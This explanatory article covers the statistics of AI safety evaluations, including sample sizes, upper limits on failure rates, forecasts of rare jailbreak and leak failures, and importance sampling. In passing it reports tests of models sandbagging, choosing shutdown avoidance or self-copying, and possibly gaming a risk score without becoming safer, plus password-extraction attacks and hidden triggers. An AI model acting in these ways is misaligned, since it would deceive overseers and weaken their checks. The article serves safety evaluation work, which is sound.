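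Two to four answers per question are reasonable on a benchmark like that when new questions are hard to get. Messing's work on safety benchmarks also found diminishing returns from further repeats. Neither result supports stopping at four runs when the aim is to rule out a rare failure, because a prompt that elicits the failure 1% of the time has a 96% chance of showing no failures in four samples.

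Tests can also contain fewer independent tasks than they appear to. The reverse-engineering test in OpenAI's card has 262 binaries, but they are versions of only 19 programs, about 14 for each. If the model's success on two versions of the same program has a correlation of 0.5, the 262 binaries give about as much information as 35 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the binaries within four attempts. The uncertainty in that figure is about ±6 percentage points if the binaries are treated as independent, and about ±15 after accounting for that correlation.

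Repeated answers similarly affect the test of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI drew three samples for each of 400 questions and reports Wilson intervals, but doesn't explain how they account for the repeats. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 1,200 answers carry as much information as 600 independent ones. An interval that treated all 1,200 as independent would then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

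Results also vary between rounds of testing. Sol failed 5% of runs on the original version of the Auto-review test and 7.3% on the updated one. With about 300 runs on each version, sampling noise alone could easily produce that difference, though the changes to the test may have contributed. Two models should therefore be compared on the same version of the test and, if possible, at the same time.

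For some of its monitoring tests, OpenAI leaves out results with fewer than three positive cases because it considers them unreliable. This is a sensible minimum, but when events are rare, an observed count of three is still compatible with an expected count anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Developers should also publish the counts they consider too small to estimate a rate from, because readers can still use them to calculate an upper limit on the rate.

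### Why don't evaluators take more samples?

Long agent tasks take a lot of time and computing. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with up to 64 other agents to help. Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, and adapting it to the official release took another 12. Repeating that work ten times in sequence would take about 17 days. Running the repeats in parallel would be faster but use just as much computing. Experts also supervised the tests for safety.

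The browser result is useful even without repeats, because a single working attack proves that Astra can produce one. But the card doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't estimate how often Astra would succeed. A single failed attempt would have been much harder to interpret, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would still be 95%.

Judging responses can take more work than generating them. If a person needed five minutes to check each of OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks, checking them all would take more than 4,500 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Automated judges make tests of this size possible, because people then need to read only the flagged cases and a sample of the unflagged ones. In a version of the Auto-review test for dots, manual review showed that the only flagged attempt was a false alarm.

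Outside testers often have only a few days. Apollo's testing lasted three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a version of Astra with visible reasoning. It still completed 30,000 runs of the data-falsification task, so computing capacity evidently wasn't the main limit for this test. A short window may limit the number of runs less than the number of different scenarios testers can design and check. Apollo used six test environments.

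Restricted access to a model can also limit testing. UK AISI couldn't complete its planned agent tests of how well monitors can follow Astra's behavior, and reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In its longest simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, and more runs wouldn't have supplied them.

Outside testers also often test a version that isn't quite final. Apollo, for example, tested a version that the card describes as near-final and representative. If later training changes a rare behavior, even 10,000 runs of the earlier version may give the wrong rate for the released version.

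### Many prompts or many repeats?

Published tests include extreme versions of both designs. OpenAI's coding simulation used 54,218 tasks with one new response each, while Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times. By the earlier variance formula, using many prompts with one sample each is the better design for estimating an average failure rate when new prompts are easy to produce.

Using many varied prompts also improves the chance of including a situation that causes trouble, since evaluators can't predict every one. OpenAI's simulation reused its employees' real work, so experts didn't have to invent each added task. Repeating 54 tasks 1,000 times each would have produced about as many responses, but it would almost certainly have missed a problem that arises in one task out of 10,000.

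Relying on single samples is hardest to justify when someone can keep trying. Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, that chance averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. A test with one attempt per scenario would have made both models look safer. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests use a similarly strict measure, under which a model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt.

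The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. In the original setup, the first method led by 32 percentage points, but it could use up to 25 responses per request while the second could use only one. When both could use at most five, the first method trailed by 50 points. This change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

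Evaluators also need repeated samples to tell whether a prompt that failed once fails often or almost never. For a request whose answer could lead to many deaths, that difference matters more than a slightly better estimate of the average failure rate. A reasonable compromise is to sample a broad set of prompts once, then resample the failures and a few especially dangerous requests many times.

### What should a report disclose?

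To calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, a reader needs the number of failures and the number of runs, preferably for each category. The report should also give the number of distinct prompts or tasks and the number of runs for each, and identify any that share a source, such as several binaries made from one program. If the developer excluded invalid runs, it should publish how many and why, because runs that crash may be more likely to involve unusual behavior than runs that finish normally.

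The way an evaluation scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a warning threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that could matter for biological weapons, and set its warning threshold at 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%. To avoid underestimating the model's knowledge, OpenAI also counted refusals and incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 54 out of 60, or 90.00%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological knowledge separately, excludes refused questions from its scores. Excluding the 16 refused or incomplete answers from OpenAI's test gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

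A report also needs to define success. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attack success rate usually counts requests with at least one successful response, not the share of all responses that succeed. They recommend stating this definition, comparing methods using the same number of responses for each, validating the judge, and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. They list seven sampling settings for two of their models, including the temperature, both truncation limits and the context length. Reports on reasoning models should also list the effort setting.

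The failure rate can also change with the model version, the system prompt, the active safeguards and how the developer chose the prompts. OpenAI built many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. An upper limit from such a test applies to similar prompts. Ordinary prompts will probably produce fewer failures, but the test can't measure how many fewer.

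Suppose a developer reports no failures in 900 runs, three on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks, and says its judge caught 45 of 50 known failures. If all runs are independent and the judge catches 90% of failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.37%. If the task alone determines whether the model fails and whether the judge misses the failure, the limit is about 1.1%. The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 78% to 97%, and using the lower end raises the 1.1% limit to about 1.3%. Readers can't calculate any of these limits if the developer reports only "0.0%".

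## Can deployment failures be forecast from an evaluation that contains none?

An evaluation that contains no failures can be used to forecast deployment failures to some extent, if it estimates each prompt's probability of causing one. A prompt that has produced only safe responses could still have a one-in-a-billion or a one-in-fifty chance of producing a failure. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every prompt in an evaluation, then extrapolate from the highest values to the larger number of prompts in deployment. In their main test, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the riskiest deployment prompts continue the pattern of the riskiest evaluation prompts, but a later test on real users' prompts suggests that they often don't.

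When an evaluation contains no failures, pass-or-fail results alone can't support a forecast of deployment failures. They give the same upper limit on the failure rate whether many of the prompts nearly caused a failure or none came close.

### From evaluation scores to a forecast

The method first converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

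A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 50% has a score of 0.37, and 99% has a score of 4.60. A score can be any real number, so every extrapolated score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Extrapolating p itself could give a probability above 1.

The survival function S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores its logarithm is nearly a straight line:

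log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, so each additional point of score makes prompts rarer by the same factor.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these is the Gumbel distribution. With location μ and scale s, its survival function is

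S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/s))

When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/s) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, S(x) is close to e^(−(x − μ)/s), and log S(x) is close to −x/s + μ/s, a straight line in x. If the highest score in a large batch of prompts follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has the same straight shape, even if the individual scores don't follow a Gumbel distribution themselves.

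This doesn't explain why the maximum should be of the Gumbel type rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest an analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is only suggestive, and the main evidence for the straight line is that it often fits.

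To find a and b, the tester ranks the m evaluation prompts by score and keeps the ten highest. The usual estimate of the survival function at the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1). The tester then fits the line by ordinary least squares, regressing the logarithms of these ten estimates on the ten scores.

The forecast for n deployment prompts is Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition, the survival function at that score is 1/n, so

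−log n = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The tester therefore reads Q(n) off the line at the point where −log S equals log n. The forecast probability p is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Substituting for Q(n) shows that −log p is proportional to n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −log p falls as a power of n, the number of prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures 999 prompts and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest-scoring prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^-4, and the tenth-highest has 10^-6. If the tester sampled one response to each prompt, they would almost certainly see no failures.

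The tenth-highest prompt has a score of −2.626 and an estimated survival of 10/1,000, whose logarithm is −4.605. For the highest prompt, the score is −2.220 and the logarithm is −6.908. The line through both points has

a = (−6.908 + 4.605)/(−2.220 + 2.626) ≈ −5.68

and b ≈ −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, which gives a score of −1.41 and a probability of 1.7%. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by 1.5.

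| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast all three of their risk measures. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment prompts. Its forecast can be read directly from the table and is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts.

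Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose chance of failure is above a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester finds the number of prompts, n, at which the line reaches that threshold, and the share is then about 1/n. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million prompts and 50% at about 2.4 billion, so about one prompt in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts. To estimate it, the tester runs a simulation that draws elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary prompts and the line for rarer ones. In the example, aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%, roughly seven times the worst-query risk.

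### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main tests, a model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured each prompt's elicitation probability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They then made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets.

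They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which matches a bell curve to all the evaluation scores, so ordinary prompts strongly influence its forecasts for extreme ones. The table gives the average log error, where 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of a hundred.

| Forecast | What the researchers measured | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
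| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | Probability of one fixed output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous information | Probability of a keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | Probability of one fixed output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Probability of one answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | Probability of one answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

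The forecasts of worst-query risk covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The fitted line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Of the forecasts for dangerous information that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

An average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, which seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of that 28%.

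Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average log error from 2.2 to 1.3 for a deployment of 10,000 prompts. The log-normal fit barely improved, probably because most of the extra prompts were ordinary.

The researchers forecast behavior frequency only when no evaluation prompt had crossed the threshold, which is the case a developer would care about most. The log-normal fit was wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. A modest error in the height of the tail becomes a very large error in the frequency of prompts above a fixed threshold.

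The forecasts of aggregate risk covered deployments of up to 500,000 prompts. The researchers had only 100,000 prompts per question, so they sampled them with replacement, which slightly underestimates the true risk of the largest deployments.

### Which results rest on one fixed output?

In the dangerous-information tests, the results for worst-query risk and aggregate risk are all based on the probability that the model writes one particular sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small it is, which made it practical to check forecasts against 90,000 prompts. But this probability excludes responses that give the same information in different words, so the true probability of eliciting the information may be far higher.

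The behavior-frequency results use the probability of one keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. These probabilities are larger than those of the whole sentence, but they apply directly only when someone can write the start of the model's response.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to ordinary use. They drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the responses that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

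The error of 0.17 isn't comparable to the 1.7 in the main test. With 100 responses per prompt, the lowest nonzero probability a tester can observe is 1%, which leaves much less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The fixed-sentence probabilities spanned many more orders of magnitude.

This version also needs failures in the evaluation. If fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword after 100 responses, the researchers increased the number of responses to 500. The evaluation could therefore contain many individual failures, even though no prompt failed more than half the time. A forecast from an evaluation with no failures requires the model's token probabilities or some other continuous measure of risk. Estimating small elicitation probabilities with less computation could make the method easier to use.

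### Forecasts of misaligned choices

The tests on misaligned choices used ordinary instructions instead of attempts to get dangerous information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. The researchers gave the same model two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They measured its probability of choosing the misaligned option under each system prompt.

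The average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, or five percentage points, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option more likely than the other, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

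They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write test prompts, a cheap one that could write many or an expensive one that could write fewer. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

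All these forecasts were for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, with prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. The added distance on the graph is small, but a larger deployment is also more likely to include a kind of prompt that the evaluation never sampled.

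Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is farther down. The method can fail if the pattern changes beyond the measured range, as it does in many lakes, which have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study these failures mathematically. They divide the error in the forecast of the worst deployment score into three main parts:

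forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt

There is also a remainder, which is small for some tails but not for all.

The noise comes from fitting the line to only ten scores. The noise has the same distribution for every model once we account for how fast scores rise as prompts become rarer. It makes the forecast too high on average, even if the true tail is straight. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but the average depth of that score corresponds to about one in 1,780, so the fitted line rises too steeply.

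In the worked example, if the true tail followed the line exactly and we repeated the evaluation many times, the average forecast score for 100,000 prompts would correspond to a probability of 5.9%, while the average score of the actual worst prompt would correspond to 2.5%. This bias grows with the ratio of deployment size to evaluation size. It may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases and saw larger overestimates in longer forecasts.

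Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove this average bias by changing the rarity assigned to each score or the depth at which the tester reads the line, but the random variation remains. In the example, even someone who knew the true line could only predict that the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts would probably be between about 1% and 5%.

If the tail curves, the forecast is too high when scores rise more slowly at greater depths and too low when they rise faster. The shape of the tail depends on the model, so a method that works well for one model may work badly for another.

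The missing kinds of prompt can cause much larger errors, always in the dangerous direction. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up a share ε of all prompts and has much higher scores than the rest. The chance that m evaluation prompts include none of this kind and n deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If ε is one in 10,000, m is 1,000 and n is 100,000, this chance is about 90%. The line then describes only the common prompts. A hidden trigger phrase is an extreme case, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry no information about how the model responds to the phrase. A better formula for extrapolating those scores wouldn't help.

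Comparing the overall distributions of evaluation and deployment scores may not reveal the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures, including KL divergence, and still differ greatly in the worst case among n prompts, where n is the number of prompts in deployment. In their construction, only two prompts in every n come from the high-risk group, which barely changes the overall comparison but determines the worst case.

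### What happened with real users' prompts?

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast underestimated the highest deployment score.

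In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and compared it with another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example because its error was large, so it isn't typical. But the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set, while Jones and colleagues extrapolated by factors of ten to 900 in their main tests.

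The difference may come from the prompts. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a model write all the prompts from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably quite similar. Real conversations include many unrelated kinds of request, and some of the riskiest kinds may be rare. The studies also used different models and risk measures, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

An offensive first word is also a narrow measure of harm. The result is good evidence that the straight-line assumption can fail on natural prompts, but we can't infer from it how often forecasts of more serious failures would be too low. Checking forecasts against real traffic would provide stronger evidence.

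### Can developers train a model so that forecasts work?

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the small set, measure its errors on the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce those errors. The splits have to keep changing because, with a fixed split, the model learned to improve the forecast only for the prompts in that split.

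The main language-model test is a game in which the system prompt contains a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to get the password, and its elicitation probability is the probability that the model's next token is the password. On average, 0.32% of the prompts in a set have been optimized to extract the password. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one.

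For passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks and correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level where the accuracy of the forecast has little practical importance. More usefully, the models trained for forecasting still answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 9 for the models trained directly against leaks.

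The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training for forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. After the researchers added a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training.

A gentler version of the method limits how far the risk scores can move from their original values. It also keeps the scores from bunching together, because bunching would reduce the forecast error without straightening the tail. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts left out of training. This result is more modest but more relevant to a developer who wants to forecast a model's risk without changing the model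 much.

Training for accurate forecasts can also make a model more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can close the gap by making the evaluation prompts riskier. In a run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore discards any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. Some scores can still rise because all prompts share the model's parameters. In the gentler version, each of the 40 WildChat sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, and the largest increase was about tenfold.

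A model might also learn to lower the measured risk without becoming safer. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. This is reassuring for this game, but more complex failures may give a model more ways to improve its score without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements that were not used in training.

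Some early runs on the WildChat prompts damaged the models so badly that their replies collapsed. The researchers fixed this in the gentler version by limiting changes at the start of the visible reply instead of the start of the hidden reasoning.

The method also needs the large-scale scores that forecasting is meant to avoid, at least for the prompts used in training. It is most useful when a developer can score one large collection of prompts and then needs many forecasts from small collections. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the held-out prompts were of the same kinds as the training prompts. There is still no evidence that training on known kinds of failure makes unknown kinds predictable.

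### Forecasting more attempts at the same requests

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model receives more prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts what happens when someone makes more attempts at each request in a fixed set. This forecast suits a persistent user better than many users with different questions.

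They assume that the chance of success per attempt, θ, varies across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)^N, the chance that N attempts all fail, over this distribution gives

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)) ≈ (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

when N is large. This is the same kind of power law as in pass@k, and α determines how fast the share of unsuccessful requests falls.

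To estimate α and β, the tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. Given a request's success rate θ, the count follows a binomial distribution, so across requests it follows a beta-binomial distribution. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. This method accounts for the possibility that a request with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a success rate of, say, one in 500.

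The most accurate version of the forecast in most of their tests starts from A(n), the observed share of requests with at least one success in n attempts:

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on 159 harmful requests, using two models, three automated ways of generating attempts and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate had an average error of 12.04 points, largely because it predicts that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

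The largest error was about six points, for a combination where the forecast was 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. In a separate comparison, increasing the attempts per request from 100 to 200 reduced the average error from 1.8 to 1.3 points, while using only 40 of the requests raised it to 2.9.

The formula can also estimate how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to succeed at least once. In three examples, the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

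These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the tester had plenty of successes to fit, because between 72% and 100% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The estimates of α and β also apply only to the requests, model, judge and way of generating attempts that were used. If some requests can never succeed, the true share of requests that succeed levels off below 100%, as with pass@k, while the formula predicts that it will keep rising.

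The method can forecast successes for individual requests that have had none, because it uses the pattern across the other requests. It can't do this when the whole evaluation contains no successes, because the best-fitting beta distribution then puts all its weight at a success rate of zero.

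## How can a very small failure rate be measured?

A tester can measure a very small failure rate by counting failures under conditions that make them common, then calculating the rate in the original model. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% by direct counting takes about 100 million samples. The faster methods need far fewer samples but rely on an assumption about the model. Researchers have checked these methods against direct counts for rates down to about one in 100,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and down to one in a billion only in tiny experimental models.

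### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y to a fixed prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls y a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate on that prompt is

P = Σ p(y) h(y)

Now take a substitute model that fails more often and gives response y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × h(y)

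The right-hand side is an average over responses from the substitute. We can therefore draw n responses from the substitute, give each failure the weight w = p(y)/q(y), and estimate

P ≈ (1/n) Σ w(y_i) h(y_i)

This method is called importance sampling. The estimate is right on average as long as the substitute can produce every failure that the original can. The tester needs the probability of each sampled response under both models, and must compute p(y) with the deployed product's sampling settings.

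Suppose the original gives a particular harmful response with probability 10^-4, and the substitute gives it half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 10^-4/0.5, or 0.0002. If 48 of 100 samples from the substitute are failures, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100, or 0.96 × 10^-4. Its relative standard error is about 10%. Sampling the original directly would take about a million samples to reach the same precision.

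The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Σ p(y)² h(y)/q(y) − P²)

A failure adds a lot to this sum if the substitute produces it much less often than the original does. The ideal substitute produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal P, and the variance would be zero. But we would need to know P to calculate those weights, so in practice testers look for a substitute close to the ideal.

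### Huge weights and missing failures

The table adds a kind of failure that the substitute rarely produces. The original's total failure rate is still 10^-4.

| Response | Original | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9999 | 0.4999 | 2.0 |
| Failure A | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Failure B | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

A tester who draws 1,000 responses from this substitute has a 90% chance of seeing no B. The estimate then comes from about 500 As and is about 2 × 10^-5, five times too low. If B appears once, its weight adds 0.8/1,000, and the estimate rises to about 8 × 10^-4, eight times too high. Almost every individual test is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests.

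With 500 As and no Bs, the usual 95% interval is narrow, from about 1.9 × 10^-5 to 2.1 × 10^-5, even though the true rate is far outside it. If the substitute could never produce B, the estimate would stay at 2 × 10^-5 no matter how many samples the tester drew.

Reichherzer and colleagues encountered both problems with altered versions of Qwen3-8B. In an encryption task, they found 21 failures in 175,104 direct samples, but none of those failing programs appeared among the substitute's failures. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low (95% interval, 50 to 122 times). In a file-conversion task, the reweighted estimate was 11 times too high. They attribute this to a rare failure that appeared once and had a huge weight.

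### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the tested model that is more prone to the behavior. A stronger alteration produces more failures but also moves the copy further from the original, which makes the importance weights more uneven. To limit this, they either draw each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities or have the copy write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest. With the second method, the weight depends only on the opening, because the rest has the same probability under both models.

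The researchers choose among the possible settings with a pilot run on 10% of the requests. The pilot's failures, reweighted to match the original model, approximate what the ideal substitute would produce. They pick the setting that gives those failures the highest weighted average log probability and use it for every request. On all the models they compared, this setting had a lower error than weaker or stronger alterations.

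Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally matched direct counts from 10,000 samples, so they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction is much smaller than in the example with one harmful response, because real failures take many forms and their weights vary.

The method also worked for unwanted behavior on harmless prompts. For two of the models, the researchers estimated how often each model flattered the user or invented facts in answer to leading questions, using 20 questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

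The direct counts support the method's estimates of around 10^-4, but they are a weak check on smaller ones. One failure in 10,000 samples gives an exact 95% interval for the failure rate of 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the direct sample. With 10,000 samples, a request with a true rate of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its directly measured rate is at least ten times too high.

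### Extrapolating between two checkpoints

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If safety training made a failure rarer, the difference between the checkpoints from before and after that training shows which tokens it discouraged. A tester can reverse that difference until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to estimate the rate in the safety-trained model.

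For any two possible next tokens, the odds at setting α are

odds(α) = odds_before × (odds_before/odds_after)^α

Setting α to 0 gives the earlier checkpoint, and −1 gives the later one. Positive values go past the earlier checkpoint, in the opposite direction from training.

For example, a failure might depend on one token, with odds of 10^-3 before training and 10^-5 after. Each unit of α multiplies the odds by 100. While failures are rare, the logarithm of the failure rate is almost a straight line in α. But a rate can't exceed 100%, so the line bends as failures become common. The table shows the estimates we get by measuring the rate and slope at one value of α and extrapolating to the later checkpoint, where the true rate is 10^-5.

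| α | Failure rate there | Extrapolated rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.06 × 10^-5 | 1.06 times too high |
| 1 | 9.1% | 2.1 × 10^-5 | 2.1 times too high |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.6 × 10^-3 | 158 times too high |

A test of 1,000 responses would find only about ten failures at α = 0.5, so the estimate would be noisy. At α = 1.5 it would find about 500, but the extrapolation would be useless. The best setting is the largest α before the line bends.

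Earlier work by Pernice and Aranguri, as Reichherzer and colleagues describe it, judged responses at several settings and fitted a line to the logarithms of their failure rates. ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs judged responses at only one setting. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing responses. Differentiating this sum and dividing by P(α) gives

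d ln P/dα = average over failures of d ln p_α(y)/dα

So the tester can calculate the slope from the failures in a single batch, using token probabilities that the software has already computed.

ALE finds the setting for that batch without a judge. It draws a small set of responses at each of a range of settings and measures their KL divergence from the earlier checkpoint. This divergence rises as failures become common and levels off when nearly every response is a failure. In a simplified model with only two outcomes, it levels off at −ln P(0), where P(0) is the earlier checkpoint's failure rate. ALE uses the shape of the curve to locate the straight stretch and samples at the upper end of that stretch.

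Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, all on coding tasks with Qwen3-8B. Of these, 29 involved a single line of code and 12 a whole function. Using 1,024 judged responses per batch, ALE came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, down to rates of about 10^-5. With the same number of judged responses per rate, direct sampling would often have found no failures. ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for the older line fit with the same number of judged responses.

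The score of 37 out of 41 excludes one task because ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the responses in a batch are failures. The researchers added that rule after seeing the direct count for this task. Without it, ALE would have overestimated the task's two failure rates by factors of about 11 and 71, and the score would have been 37 out of 43.

Importance sampling had a smaller median error than ALE on the single-line tasks, where each failure takes essentially one form. When the researchers used a judged pilot to choose the substitute, the median error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but this took about four times as many judged responses. On whole functions, reweighting was sometimes off by very large factors because the substitute didn't produce the right failures. ALE's extrapolation can still work in such cases, but only if the straight line also fits the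 unobserved failures.

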